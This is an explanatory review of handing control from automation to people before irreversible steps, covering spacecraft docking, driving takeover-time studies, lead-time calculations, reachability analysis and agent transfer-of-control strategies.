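# Handing control from automation to people before an irreversible step: how much time is needed, and when override is forbidden

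## What does it mean to hand over control before an irreversible step?

Automated systems drive cars, dock spacecraft, fly aircraft, help run nuclear power stations and send payments. In all of these settings, a person sometimes has to step in shortly before an irreversible step. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call this a handover or takeover of control, and they study how much time the person needs. Regulators and designers use the answers to set limits. Some limits require the machine to alert a person early, while others prevent people from intervening just before the step.

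A capsule approaching the International Space Station can stop with little consequence while it is still far away. In February 2017, the computers of an uncrewed SpaceX Dragon found a wrong value in their data about the station's position and broke off the approach. The ship reset for another try 24 hours later, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *SpaceX Dragon docking with ISS waved off* (2017). A retreat can also be planned. NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Successfully Docks to Station* recounts that on the first flight of the crew version in 2019, the capsule came within 150 metres of the station, then backed off to 180 metres before making its final approach.

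Two spacecraft can dock safely only within narrow margins of speed and alignment. Fehse's *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft* (2003) warns that a craft outside those margins risks hitting the other at the wrong point and causing serious damage. In the last few metres, a thruster burst may come too late to reverse the capsule but still be strong enough to tilt it or push it sideways, so that it makes contact out of alignment. This is an inference from the tolerances, not a test result. Firing makes even less sense once the docking mechanism has caught hold. On Space Shuttle dockings, NASA (2013) explains, both vehicles switched off their thrusters and drifted while the mechanism drew them so close together that a small wobble could bring parts into contact that should never touch.

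The last point at which a crew can intervene depends on the vehicle. SpaceX's flight commentary includes a "crew hands off point" about two metres from the docking port. Europe's cargo ship, the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), seems to have let the crew intervene later. The European Space Agency (ESA) writes in *Astronaut's role in mission control* that astronauts could interrupt its approach at any moment.

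### The basic terms

The *point of no return* is the last moment at which some available action can still prevent the irreversible outcome. For the capsule, that outcome is a damaging collision, and the point of no return comes before the collision because thrusters need time to work. *Lead time* is how long the situation allows, measured from the moment the system calls a person, or the moment that person could first act, to the point of no return. *Takeover time* is how long the person needs to get from the request to the first deliberate control input. The two are easy to confuse because both are measured in seconds.

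A *takeover* happens when a person assumes control of a task that automation was performing, whether the system asked for it or the person decided alone. *Override* is a narrower term, meaning a human input that replaces or cancels what the automation is doing. EASA's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), a European rulemaking proposal, cites a crash at Nagoya, Japan, among its reasons for change. The crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions, and the aircraft ended up badly out of trim, at high thrust and with its nose too high, and stalled. The crew had not overridden the autopilot, because it was still acting on the aircraft while they were.

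An *abort* is a command that stops the operation and sends the system to a safe state without the person steering it. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can wait without further harm, such as a stopped car or a paused program. Not every system has one at every moment, because some, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot pause.

### Four jobs for the person

A person may approve a step in advance, veto it, abort it once it has begun, or steer by hand. "Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for all of these, but it is more useful to name the specific job. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase, separates a loop that gives a person information from one that gives a person control, and argues that placing a human "in" or "on" the loop tells a reader little about who controls what.

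Approval means that nothing happens until somebody agrees. ATV controllers in Toulouse commanded the last few metres of the approach only after the astronauts had authorised it. If the system can wait safely, the approver can take as long as they need to decide. But the decision is hard, because the approver has to be satisfied that everything is in order, including things that have not happened yet. A sound approval may also no longer hold if conditions change a minute later.

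With a veto, unlike an approval, the system goes ahead unless someone objects in time. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes both arrangements for the same sort of task, repairing faults in a simulated life-support system. In the paper's own experiment, the most automated aid carried out the repair once the operator had confirmed it. An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues used an aid that acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval. Someone with a veto has to understand roughly what an approver has to understand, but within a time limit, and looking away has the same effect as agreeing.

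Lorenz and colleagues found that participants with the veto spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses than participants whose aid only recommended actions, and coped better when the automation later failed completely. Manzey and colleagues are cautious about this result because the fixed interval put the two groups under different time pressure and practice effects were strong. The result is still a reason not to assume that more automation always leaves the person less prepared.

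Aborting requires much less understanding, because the person only has to recognise that something is wrong, not know why or how to fix it. The station crew could send the ATV four commands, HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE and ABORT. ESCAPE and ABORT had the same effect, but ABORT ran on separate software and hardware in case the ship's main computers had failed. The astronauts decided by watching a few quantities, mainly the ship's position relative to the station and whether it was staying inside its approach corridor. A photograph from August 2014, published by ESA, shows the astronaut Alexander Gerst checking the closing speed by holding a plastic ruler against the video screen, with the ship a few metres away and a red abort button on the panel. The Register (2008) reported that before the first ATV docked, the station crew tested RETREAT, which sent the ship back to a point 19 metres away, and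 then ESCAPE, which sent it clear of the station.

Distance also determined who should decide. When a fault appeared more than 20 metres out, the crew's main duty was to report it, because the ground controllers could see far more data and still had time to choose the best response. Inside 20 metres, the crew could send the ship away themselves.

Steering by hand is the most demanding task, because the person must know the current state of the vehicle, predict what it will do next, and keep correcting it. The ATV crew never had to do this, but the two astronauts on the first crewed Dragon flight in 2020 did. According to Space Today, they paused 220 metres from the station and used touchscreen controls to move the capsule in every direction, to show how a crew could dock if the automatic system failed.

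In a handover, a person has to know what the machine is doing as well as take the controls. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) reports a trial of remote control for a bolt-tightening robot. Over 20 attempts, an experienced operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the robot to working it through a force-feedback handle. Nineteen attempts succeeded, but in the other the robot arm collided with itself and the operator did not notice. The robot stood still during each handover, so the delay did no harm, whereas a moving vehicle would have kept travelling while the operator took over.

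The time a person needs to take over therefore depends on what they have to do, even within a single system. Ten seconds may be enough to press an abort button but far too short to dock a spacecraft by hand. When designers can't give people enough time to steer, they can often still let them abort, as long as the system has a safe state to go to.

### Why the step cannot be taken back

Momentum is the most familiar reason an outcome becomes certain before it happens. The Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a cargo spacecraft, weighed about 20 tonnes and could not stop instantly, and neither can a car approaching an obstacle. An engineer who knows the speed, the distance and the available braking force can calculate when it becomes too late to stop.

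A step can also become irreversible because the alternatives have run out. A pilot accelerating for take-off uses up runway, and at some point too little is left to stop. An aircraft that has burned its reserve fuel can no longer fly to another airport, and a spacecraft short of propellant cannot make a second attempt at docking. The decisive moment may pass long before anything looks dangerous, while the machine is still flying normally. Docking involves both momentum and lost alternatives, because the capsule is moving as it approaches and can no longer use its thrusters to escape after capture.

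The remaining, non-physical reason is that the action's effect now lies with someone else, as when a payment reaches another bank or a recipient opens a message. In software, the *commit point* is the moment after which the program can no longer withdraw an action's outside effect. Cancelling is trivial before that point, but afterwards the sender can only take new actions, such as asking for a refund or sending a correction. These depend on other people's cooperation, and a correction does not make anyone forget what they read. The approach to a commit point is also fast and invisible. A capsule takes half an hour to cover its last 250 metres, whereas a program may decide on a transfer and complete it in less time than a person takes to read the amount. Unless a designer has deliberately added a delay, the lead time can be close to zero.

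### Three kinds of limit

Rules about handover often come as a number of seconds, and that makes it easy to mistake one kind for another.

A *minimum lead-time rule* requires whoever builds a machine to ensure that a person gets at least a set amount of time before control passes to them. On the road, the automated system's request that the driver take over is formally called a *transition demand*. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, such as stopping. UN rules set a limit of this kind for automated lane-keeping cars, normally giving the driver ten seconds before the manoeuvre begins. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) gives a more general example, a requirement that early warnings of failing automation use estimates of the time the user needs to adjust.

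A *cut-off* limits the person instead. It is the time, distance or state after which procedure forbids manual intervention or the system refuses it. NASA-STD-8719.29 includes an exception of this sort. It requires that a spacecraft's crew be able to override higher-level software and automation when the transition to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event. If the transition would cause one, the standard does not require designers to provide the override, even if the crew is alert, skilled and right about the fault.

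The third kind governs what an analyst may assume. A *credited operator action* is a human action that a safety analysis may count on because someone has shown that there is enough time for it. Nuclear engineers use the idea when they assess whether a plant would survive an accident. If the analysis may not count on operators during the first period after an alarm, automatic systems have to keep the plant safe for that long without help. The operators may still act at once, and probably will, but the plant's safety must not depend on it.

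As an example with invented figures, a machine might have to warn its operator at least 10 seconds before trouble and ignore manual input in the last 2 seconds, while its safety analysis assumes no human action in the first 60 seconds. These limits are compatible. With the minimum warning, the operator has about 8 seconds to act and may well prevent the accident, but the safety analysis doesn't rely on that. The 10-second minimum doesn't prove that people can manage in 10 seconds, because it can be a compromise between what operators need and how far ahead a sensor can see. Only tests with people can show whether the warning is long enough.

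### Why watching is slower than doing

Such tests have to account for the fact that someone who has been watching a machine fly, drive or run a process usually reacts to a failure more slowly than someone who has been doing it by hand. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

In the classic experiment, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and then let the program fail. Participants with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost it because they shifted from active to passive processing of information, and found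 that those who kept more control over the task lost less situation awareness.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, point out that a person in direct control plans, chooses responses and carries them out, while someone monitoring automation only scans the displays and compares them with what they should show. The person in control therefore already understands the current situation when something fails, but the person monitoring has to notice the failure, work out what it means and find a response, and can lose time at each stage.

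Boredom and misplaced confidence make people worse at monitoring automation, and competing tasks seem to matter too. In an older flight-simulation study that Gouraud and colleagues review, participants caught over 70% of engine faults when they checked for them by hand. They caught far fewer when automation did the checking and they had two other tasks, but the drop disappeared when watching the automation was their only task. People may therefore monitor automation quite well when they have nothing else to do, at least for the length of an experiment, but few real operators have only that task.

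*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured part of the delay. In it, 204 students managed simulated air traffic in which some pairs of aircraft were in conflict, meaning they were on course to pass too close to each other. For half the students, the software highlighted possible conflicts and left the decision to them. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups it missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to fix the ones it missed, although they fixed about as many.

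That figure is not a takeover time as defined above. No alarm told the students that the software had failed, so the measured time includes the time they took to notice. The comparison is also between more and less automation, with no group working entirely by hand, and the students were not professional controllers. Still, 12 seconds is long compared with the few seconds that some handovers allow, and most of these students did eventually get the right answer. A late correct answer is still useful when an air traffic conflict is minutes away, but not when a capsule is two metres from its port.

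## How is the minimum lead time calculated?

Designers can check whether a person's response will come in time with a simple inequality:

> lead time ≥ detection time + takeover time + corrective-action time + margin

*Detection time* is how long a sensor or a person takes to register a problem after its first sign. Engineers can measure it by staging faults. If a designer counts the lead time from the alarm instead, the calculation omits detection time because detection has already happened.

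*Takeover time* differs between people and between occasions, so experiments, such as those with drivers, produce a spread of times. The designer has to choose a percentile of that spread by deciding how many late takeovers are acceptable. For example, 99 takeovers in 100 take no longer than the 99th-percentile time.

*Corrective-action time* runs from the first input until the correction has worked. An engineer can measure it in tests or calculate it from what the machine can do, but has to choose which manoeuvre to assume, since a gentle one takes longer than a violent one. This term is easy to count twice. If the engineer has defined the point of no return as the last moment to begin the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre happens after that point and does not belong in the sum.

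Designers choose the *margin* to cover errors in everything else. *Orbital Rendezvous* (Geller, 2007) gives formulas for a related quantity, the smallest distance at which ground controllers can safely manage one spacecraft's approach to another. The formulas combine the delay between manoeuvres with errors in the spacecraft's estimated positions, in the thruster firings and in the model of their surroundings. They were accurate to within 25% when checked against a more detailed analysis. A designer who relies on a formula like that needs a margin at least as large as its error.

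### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A machine takes 1 second to detect a fault, and the operator's manoeuvre takes 3 seconds. Takeover times follow a *lognormal* distribution, in which most values are fairly short and a few are very long. Their median is 2.5 seconds, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. The margin is zero, to keep the sums simple.

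Any percentile of this curve equals 2.5 × e^(0.5z), where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the percentile. For the 99th percentile, z is 2.33, so the takeover time is 8.0 seconds.

| Takeover time used | Seconds | Lead time needed | Takeovers that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.83 | 6.8 s | about 40% |
| 95th percentile | 5.7 | 9.7 s | 5% |
| 99th percentile | 8.0 | 12.0 s | 1% |
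| 99.9th percentile | 11.7 | 15.7 s | 0.1% |

A designer who plans for the average operator would therefore give four operators in ten too little time. Even planning for the 99th percentile may not be strict enough. If the machine hands over control 10,000 times a year, about 100 takeovers will come too late, which might be tolerable if a late takeover delays a delivery but not if it causes a collision.

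The longest times are also the least certain. A trial with 50 takeovers will contain, on average, only one slower than the 98th percentile, so the 99.9th percentile has to be estimated from the assumed shape of the curve. A slightly wider curve, with a log standard deviation of 0.6, has the same median but a 99th percentile of 10.1 seconds. The nuclear industry's timed exercises with operators have the same problem of small samples and long tails.

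### Adding up worst cases

In the example, only the takeover time varied. In practice, detection and manoeuvre times vary too. If the delays are independent, adding the 99th percentile of each usually overestimates the lead time needed, because a slow detection seldom coincides with a slow takeover.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that two delays each average 4 seconds and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 second. Each has a 99th percentile of 6.33 seconds, so the shortcut gives 12.7 seconds. But the two together take no more than 11.3 seconds 99% of the time, and only about one case in 2,000 lasts longer than 12.7. A designer who accepts being late once in 100 times would therefore allow 1.4 seconds more than necessary by using the shortcut.

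Delays often share a cause, though. Thick smoke can hide an obstacle from both a camera and the operator who has just taken the controls. If smoke raises both average delays to 6 seconds and nothing else changes, about a third of responses will take longer than 12.7 seconds, which tests in clear air would not reveal.

Adding percentiles from separate tests can underestimate the total delay if each test took place in good conditions. Adding the longest possible value of each delay avoids this error. An analyst who assumes the delays are independent will also misjudge how often they run long together. Two independent delays both exceed their 99th percentiles once in 10,000 times, but if the same cause lengthens both, this may happen close to once in 100 times. It is safer to time the whole sequence, from the first sign of trouble to the finished correction, under the conditions that slow every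 step at once.

### Finding the point of no return

Engineers find the point of no return from the machine's dynamics, or how its position and speed respond to the controls. For a car braking in a straight line, one formula is enough. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, gives the minimum stopping distance as v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the strongest available deceleration.

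Assuming a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 12 metres from 50 km/h. If a wall is 100 metres ahead of the faster car, the *time to collision* is 3.6 seconds. To avoid hitting it by braking, the driver has to start within 1.9 seconds, which is the *time to brake*. The review describes similar figures for steering and for accelerating hard. The largest of these three times is the *time to react*, the longest the driver can wait before acting.

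That figure assumes the person will choose the manoeuvre that still works. If swerving could save the car but the driver brakes, the earlier deadline for braking applies. Designers should therefore calculate the point of no return for the action they expect the person to take, which may not be the best action the machine could perform.

An automated car can also calculate its deadline while driving. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes a design for such cars and defines a "last safe intervention time". The software considers paths that follow the current plan up to some moment and then switch to an escape manoeuvre at the limit of what the vehicle is allowed to do. The deadline is the latest moment at which switching still keeps the predicted risk acceptable. If there is no such moment, the time left is zero.

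Roboticists use a more general concept, the inevitable collision state, for machines with more complicated movements. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which the robot will eventually hit something, whatever path it follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall, that has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a collision.

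LaValle also imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, the plane may have no way to avoid a crash, so a collision counts as inevitable from every position in the cave. It also counts as inevitable from every state outside the cave in which the plane can no longer avoid flying in.

*Backward reachability* calculates these regions by working backwards from the failure. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) distinguishes the *failure set*, where the failure has already happened, from the *backward reachable tube*. Failure is inevitable inside the tube, so its edge is the point of no return.

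*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game between two players. One controls the machine and tries to avoid failure, while the other represents disturbances, such as wind or another vehicle, and tries to cause it. In the paper's example of two aircraft, failure means coming within five miles of each other horizontally, the minimum separation US rules require.

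The engineer gives every state a number, typically its distance from failure, with zero or less for states that have already failed. The calculation then works backwards in time to find the smallest distance each state would lead to if both players acted optimally. If that distance is positive, some way of controlling the machine will keep it safe; otherwise, the disturbance can force a failure and the state belongs to the tube. Exactly on the tube's edge, only the best possible control input still avoids failure.

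A machine inside the tube can sometimes still avoid failure, because real wind seldom blows in the worst possible way at every moment. In this respect the method places the point of no return too early, which is safer than placing it too late. But it also assumes immediate, perfect reactions, which people don't have, so the handover has to begin well outside the tube. For example, a car at 100 km/h travels about 220 metres during an 8-second takeover.

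Bansal and colleagues explain that the traditional method of calculation divides the possible states into a grid, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Faster methods exist for particular kinds of system. *Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations via Reachability Analysis* reports calculating in milliseconds which orbits a spacecraft could reach, using models of how two craft move relative to each other.

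*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), which deals with autonomous vehicles, notes that the exact set of reachable states is often extremely difficult or impossible to compute. Its method calculates a set that is too large and then refines it for as long as time allows. The set may therefore include an obstacle that the vehicle could not actually reach, so the error leads to unnecessary warnings rather than missed ones. Errors in the model itself, such as treating an icy road as dry, can also cause missed warnings, so the calculation needs a margin for them.

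### How far the sensors can see

A machine can't warn anyone about an obstacle before detecting it, so its sensor range limits the lead time it can offer, however much time people need. For a stationary obstacle, the longest possible lead time is the sensor range minus the stopping distance, all divided by the speed.

Suppose the sensors on the car in the braking example have a range of 200 metres. At 100 km/h the car needs 48 metres to stop, and it covers the other 152 metres in 5.5 seconds. If detection takes 1 second, the driver has 4.5 seconds to begin braking. With the invented takeover times used above, about 12% of drivers would be too late. A rule requiring 12 seconds of warning would not help, because the sensors' range is too short to provide it.

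Driving more slowly would give drivers more time, because the car would need less distance to stop and take longer to cover the distance that remains. At 72 km/h, the stopping distance falls to 25 metres and drivers have almost 8 seconds, so only about 1% would be too late.

Robots can apply the same reasoning without any person involved. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes a simulated four-rotor drone that can detect obstacles only within two metres. Before the drone enters a place that might contain an obstacle, its planned path must give it a clear view of that place from within two metres and leave enough room to brake. The planner computes the braking path together with the main one.

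*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* explains that when obstacles can move and a robot sees only part of its surroundings, nobody can, in general, guarantee that no collision will happen. The paper gives a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be at rest if something hits it. A handover rule based on sensor range cannot guarantee enough warning either, because a vehicle can come round a corner with less warning than the rule assumes.

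Communication delay sometimes rules out a handover entirely. *Rendezvous Mission Risk Reduction Through Passively Safe Orbital Rendezvous* (2019) studies a spacecraft that has to catch a container of samples in orbit around Mars. Controllers on Earth can't steer the final approach because radio signals take too long to reach them, so the spacecraft has to do it automatically, using its own sensors.

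### When the deadline can move

Slowing a car gives the driver more time, and a software agent can sometimes give a person more time by postponing a deadline. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe worked out when an agent should hand a decision to a person, when it should postpone the deadline and when it should take the decision back.

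The idea came from failures in a system called Electric Elves, which gave members of a research group at the University of Southern California software agents named Friday. Each Friday told colleagues whether its user would be on time for a meeting. In an early version, a Friday that left this decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. When the time ran out, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

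The researchers replaced the fixed limit with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are planned sequences of handovers and delays. In their notation, H means giving the decision to the human, A means giving it to the agent, and D means postponing the deadline. Under H(5)A, the agent waits up to five minutes for the person and then decides. Under HDA, it asks the person, postpones the deadline if no answer comes, and eventually decides for itself.

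They compare strategies by *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If the quality of each decision stays constant, the expected utility of HA is:

> EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q₁ − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q₂ − W(T)]

Here p(t) describes how likely the person is to answer at time t, Q₁ is the value of the person's decision, and W(t) is the value lost by making everyone wait until t. If the person has not answered by time T, the agent takes the decision back. S(T) is the probability that this happens, and Q₂ is the value of the agent's own decision. The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the last term covers the rest.

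If the agent postpones the deadline by d minutes at time Δ, at a cost of c, the total cost of deciding at a later time t becomes W(Δ) + W(t − d) − W(Δ − d) + c. The cost already incurred remains, but later cost grows as if it were d minutes earlier.

In an invented example, the person's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 4. The person takes 5 minutes on average to answer, with the same chance of answering in each minute. Waiting t minutes subtracts 0.1 × t² points, so each minute subtracts more than the one before.

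If the agent decides immediately, it scores 4. If it waits for as long as the person takes, it scores 5 on average. It does best, scoring about 6.5, if it takes the decision back after 6 minutes, because until then the chance of getting a better answer outweighs the expected loss from waiting, and afterwards it does not. If the agent can postpone the deadline by 6 minutes at that point for a penalty of 1, and then waits up to 6 minutes more, the average rises to about 7.0. Postponing is worthwhile if the penalty is below about 2.5.

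Scerri and colleagues also show that an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, rather than take the decision back, if the chance of an answer stays constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate. An irreversible step does not meet this condition, because the harm jumps at the point of no return. The agent therefore has to take the decision back early enough to carry out its own action before that point. An automated car that stops when its driver does not respond follows the same HA pattern.

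The paper's calculations show how much the best strategy depends on the person. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding immediately scored 14.8, waiting indefinitely scored −277, and waiting for a time and then taking the decision back scored 41.9. Adding a postponement raised the last score slightly, to 42.05. When the user was away from the department, the same postponement lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. Extra time helps little if the person is unlikely to answer, and it still inconveniences everyone else.

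The system monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months in 2000. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the early version, although the study had no control group. Users could set limits, such as requiring an agent to ask them before acting in the last five minutes before a meeting. A rule like this only works if the user can answer within those five minutes.

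The model covers one decision at a time. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out an important problem, which is that a person who receives many decisions from an agent is less likely to answer each one promptly. A takeover time measured with a single request may therefore be much too short for someone responsible for several machines.

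## How long do people need to take over, and how well do they then perform?

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving research. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the automation drives, the car signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers measure the time until the first deliberate input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate once the volunteer has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, because smaller movements may be accidental.

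Driving researchers use the term *time budget* for the time a driver has to take over. They often measure it up to the collision, so it is longer than the lead time defined above, which ends at the point of no return.

### Five seconds or seven

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared two warning times in a BMW simulator. The participants were 32 BMW employees with an average age of 28. While the automation drove along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h, they worked on a task that kept their eyes on a screen. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and did not need watching unless it requested a takeover. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in the lane, and a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. Half the participants had 5 seconds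 before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and the other half had 7. A separate group drove the same route by hand, with no warning.

With the 5-second budget, drivers began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average and to steer after 2.27 seconds. With the 7-second budget, they began to brake after 3.10 seconds and to steer after 3.65 seconds. The drivers with more time used part of the extra two seconds before acting and had the rest left for the manoeuvre.

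Both time budgets are tight. A driver stopping from 120 km/h must start braking within 2.9 seconds of the request when the budget is 5 seconds, and within 4.9 seconds when it is 7, assuming the car can brake as hard as the one in the earlier stopping-distance example. The average driver who braked in the 5-second group had less than a second to spare. Drivers who swerved into the empty middle lane could start a little later.

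Gold and colleagues analysed 15 drivers who had the shorter time to take over and 13 who had the longer time, after excluding four who had been paying extra attention to the road. We can learn almost nothing about the slowest drivers from groups that small.

### When nothing is about to go wrong

A car also has to hand over control in calm conditions, for example before it leaves a motorway. Eriksson and Stanton studied such handovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), with 26 drivers who either read a newspaper or monitored the automation until the car prompted them. The drivers were aged 20 to 52 and the simulated car travelled at 70 mph, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017).

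In Eriksson and Stanton's study, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. They responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when they had a newspaper to read. Eriksson and Stanton criticised other researchers for designing handovers around the average driver. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) repeats their advice that designers plan for the whole range of times.

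The driver who took longest may have been able to act sooner, since nothing on the road required a faster response. But if the automation had switched off after 10 seconds, on the assumption that every driver would be ready by then, no one would have been in control of that car for the next 15 seconds.

### What slows people down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Individual times must have varied even more, because each average combines fast and slow drivers.

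Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate how much each circumstance changes the average takeover time when the others stay the same. Their baseline is an urgent takeover with an audible request, by a driver who has been looking at something other than the road, is not holding a device, and does not have to account for other road users.

| Situation | Estimated average takeover time |
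|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No audible request | 2.66 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Holding a device adds 0.56 seconds in this table. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at experiments that compared the two conditions directly, the difference was 1.33 seconds. Part of the reason may be that the model expresses the effect as a percentage of takeover time. In the model, drivers with a handheld device take about 26% longer, which is almost 0.9 seconds when the situation is not urgent. Drivers have to put the device down and return their hands to the wheel, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this takes longer than noticing and understanding the request.

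A visual task slowed drivers by only 0.29 seconds if their hands were free. Closing their eyes before the request added 1.19 seconds, although that figure comes from five studies or fewer. Tasks that involved listening or hard thinking had no clear effect on the average response time. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, which is easy to miss while reading, but there were few direct comparisons.

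The effect of age is less clear. Six experiments comparing younger and older drivers, in one case with average ages of 23 and 67, showed no consistent difference. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) also found mixed results in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. In one experiment they list, older drivers who had been reading took over in 4.33 seconds and younger ones in 3.61, while another found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people react more slowly but drive more cautiously, so they may take over promptly even when they could wait. Older people may also become less absorbed in other tasks. Few experiments have included anyone over 80.

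Practice has a stronger effect. People took over about one second faster the second time than the first. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* reports that transitions also became quicker with experience among 20 people who travelled through real rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a car whose automation the researchers simulated.

Experimental averages may not apply to drivers who rarely have to take over. In 92 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the same people took part under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not a participant's first. A driver who has to take over twice a year may respond more like a beginner every time.

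Liang and colleagues count 23 factors that influence takeover time and conclude that researchers have not agreed on a single figure for all situations. The factors also affect one another, and experiments differ in so many ways that the effect of any one factor is hard to isolate.

### Why more time leads to later responses

The time budget has one of the largest effects on takeover time. In direct comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with a long budget took 1.35 seconds longer to take over than drivers with a short one. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested four budgets at 60 km/h in an experiment that Liang and colleagues include in their review. The last column of the table shows the budget minus the average takeover time.

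| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.9 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.0 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.5 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.9 s |

Drivers given 11 seconds to take over did so 1.4 seconds later than drivers given 3, but they still had over six seconds more to steer or brake. Comparing takeover times alone would therefore make the shortest time budget look best.

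Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to drivers having no reason to act as fast as they can. Drivers who are not in danger sensibly check their mirrors, adjust their seat and look at the road before they touch the controls. A driver with 3 seconds has to skip most of these steps.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite evidence that drivers brake in response to *looming*, rather than after a fixed reaction time. Looming is how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing relative to the distance left. When the gap closes slowly, people brake later because the threat grows more slowly.

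Takeover times measured under pressure therefore show roughly how quickly people can act if they must, while times measured in calm conditions show how long they take if nobody hurries them. Drivers may respond more slowly to an early, non-urgent reminder than the times measured under pressure suggest. Using the calm times in an emergency calculation may overestimate how long drivers need.

Liang and colleagues cite research in which very long time budgets brought little further improvement in safety, and a warning that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The studies they list recommend budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because speed and traffic varied, and partly because the researchers had different aims. One study that aimed for safe but efficient takeovers settled on 10 seconds. In another, which asked about participants' experience,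 older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

### After the first input

Takeover time doesn't include the time the driver needs to drive well again. Several measures suggest that a quick first input often comes before the driver has understood the situation.

In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who took over from the automation manoeuvred much more roughly than those already driving by hand. With 5 seconds to respond, their peak acceleration in any direction averaged 6.8 metres per second squared, compared with 2.9 for the manual drivers. With 7 seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Hard braking endangers vehicles behind, and a tyre near the limit of its grip can slide.

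Most drivers who changed lanes used the side mirror and the indicator, but only a minority looked over their shoulder into the blind spot. The middle lane was always empty in this experiment, but Gold and colleagues point out that drivers in both groups could have hit a vehicle if one had been there. Drivers given 5 seconds checked their mirrors and blind spot less often than those given 7, and three drivers in the 5-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

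*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025) combined 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went together with stronger braking and steering forces and less steady lane position. A short takeover time is therefore poor evidence of a safe takeover. Hurrying may cause some of the rougher control, but emergencies also force drivers to act both quickly and sharply.

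Wang and Zhou provide the most extensive evidence from real roads. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars had *Level 2* automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. After reviewing the recordings, they kept the 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane, and excluded those immediately followed by a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light.

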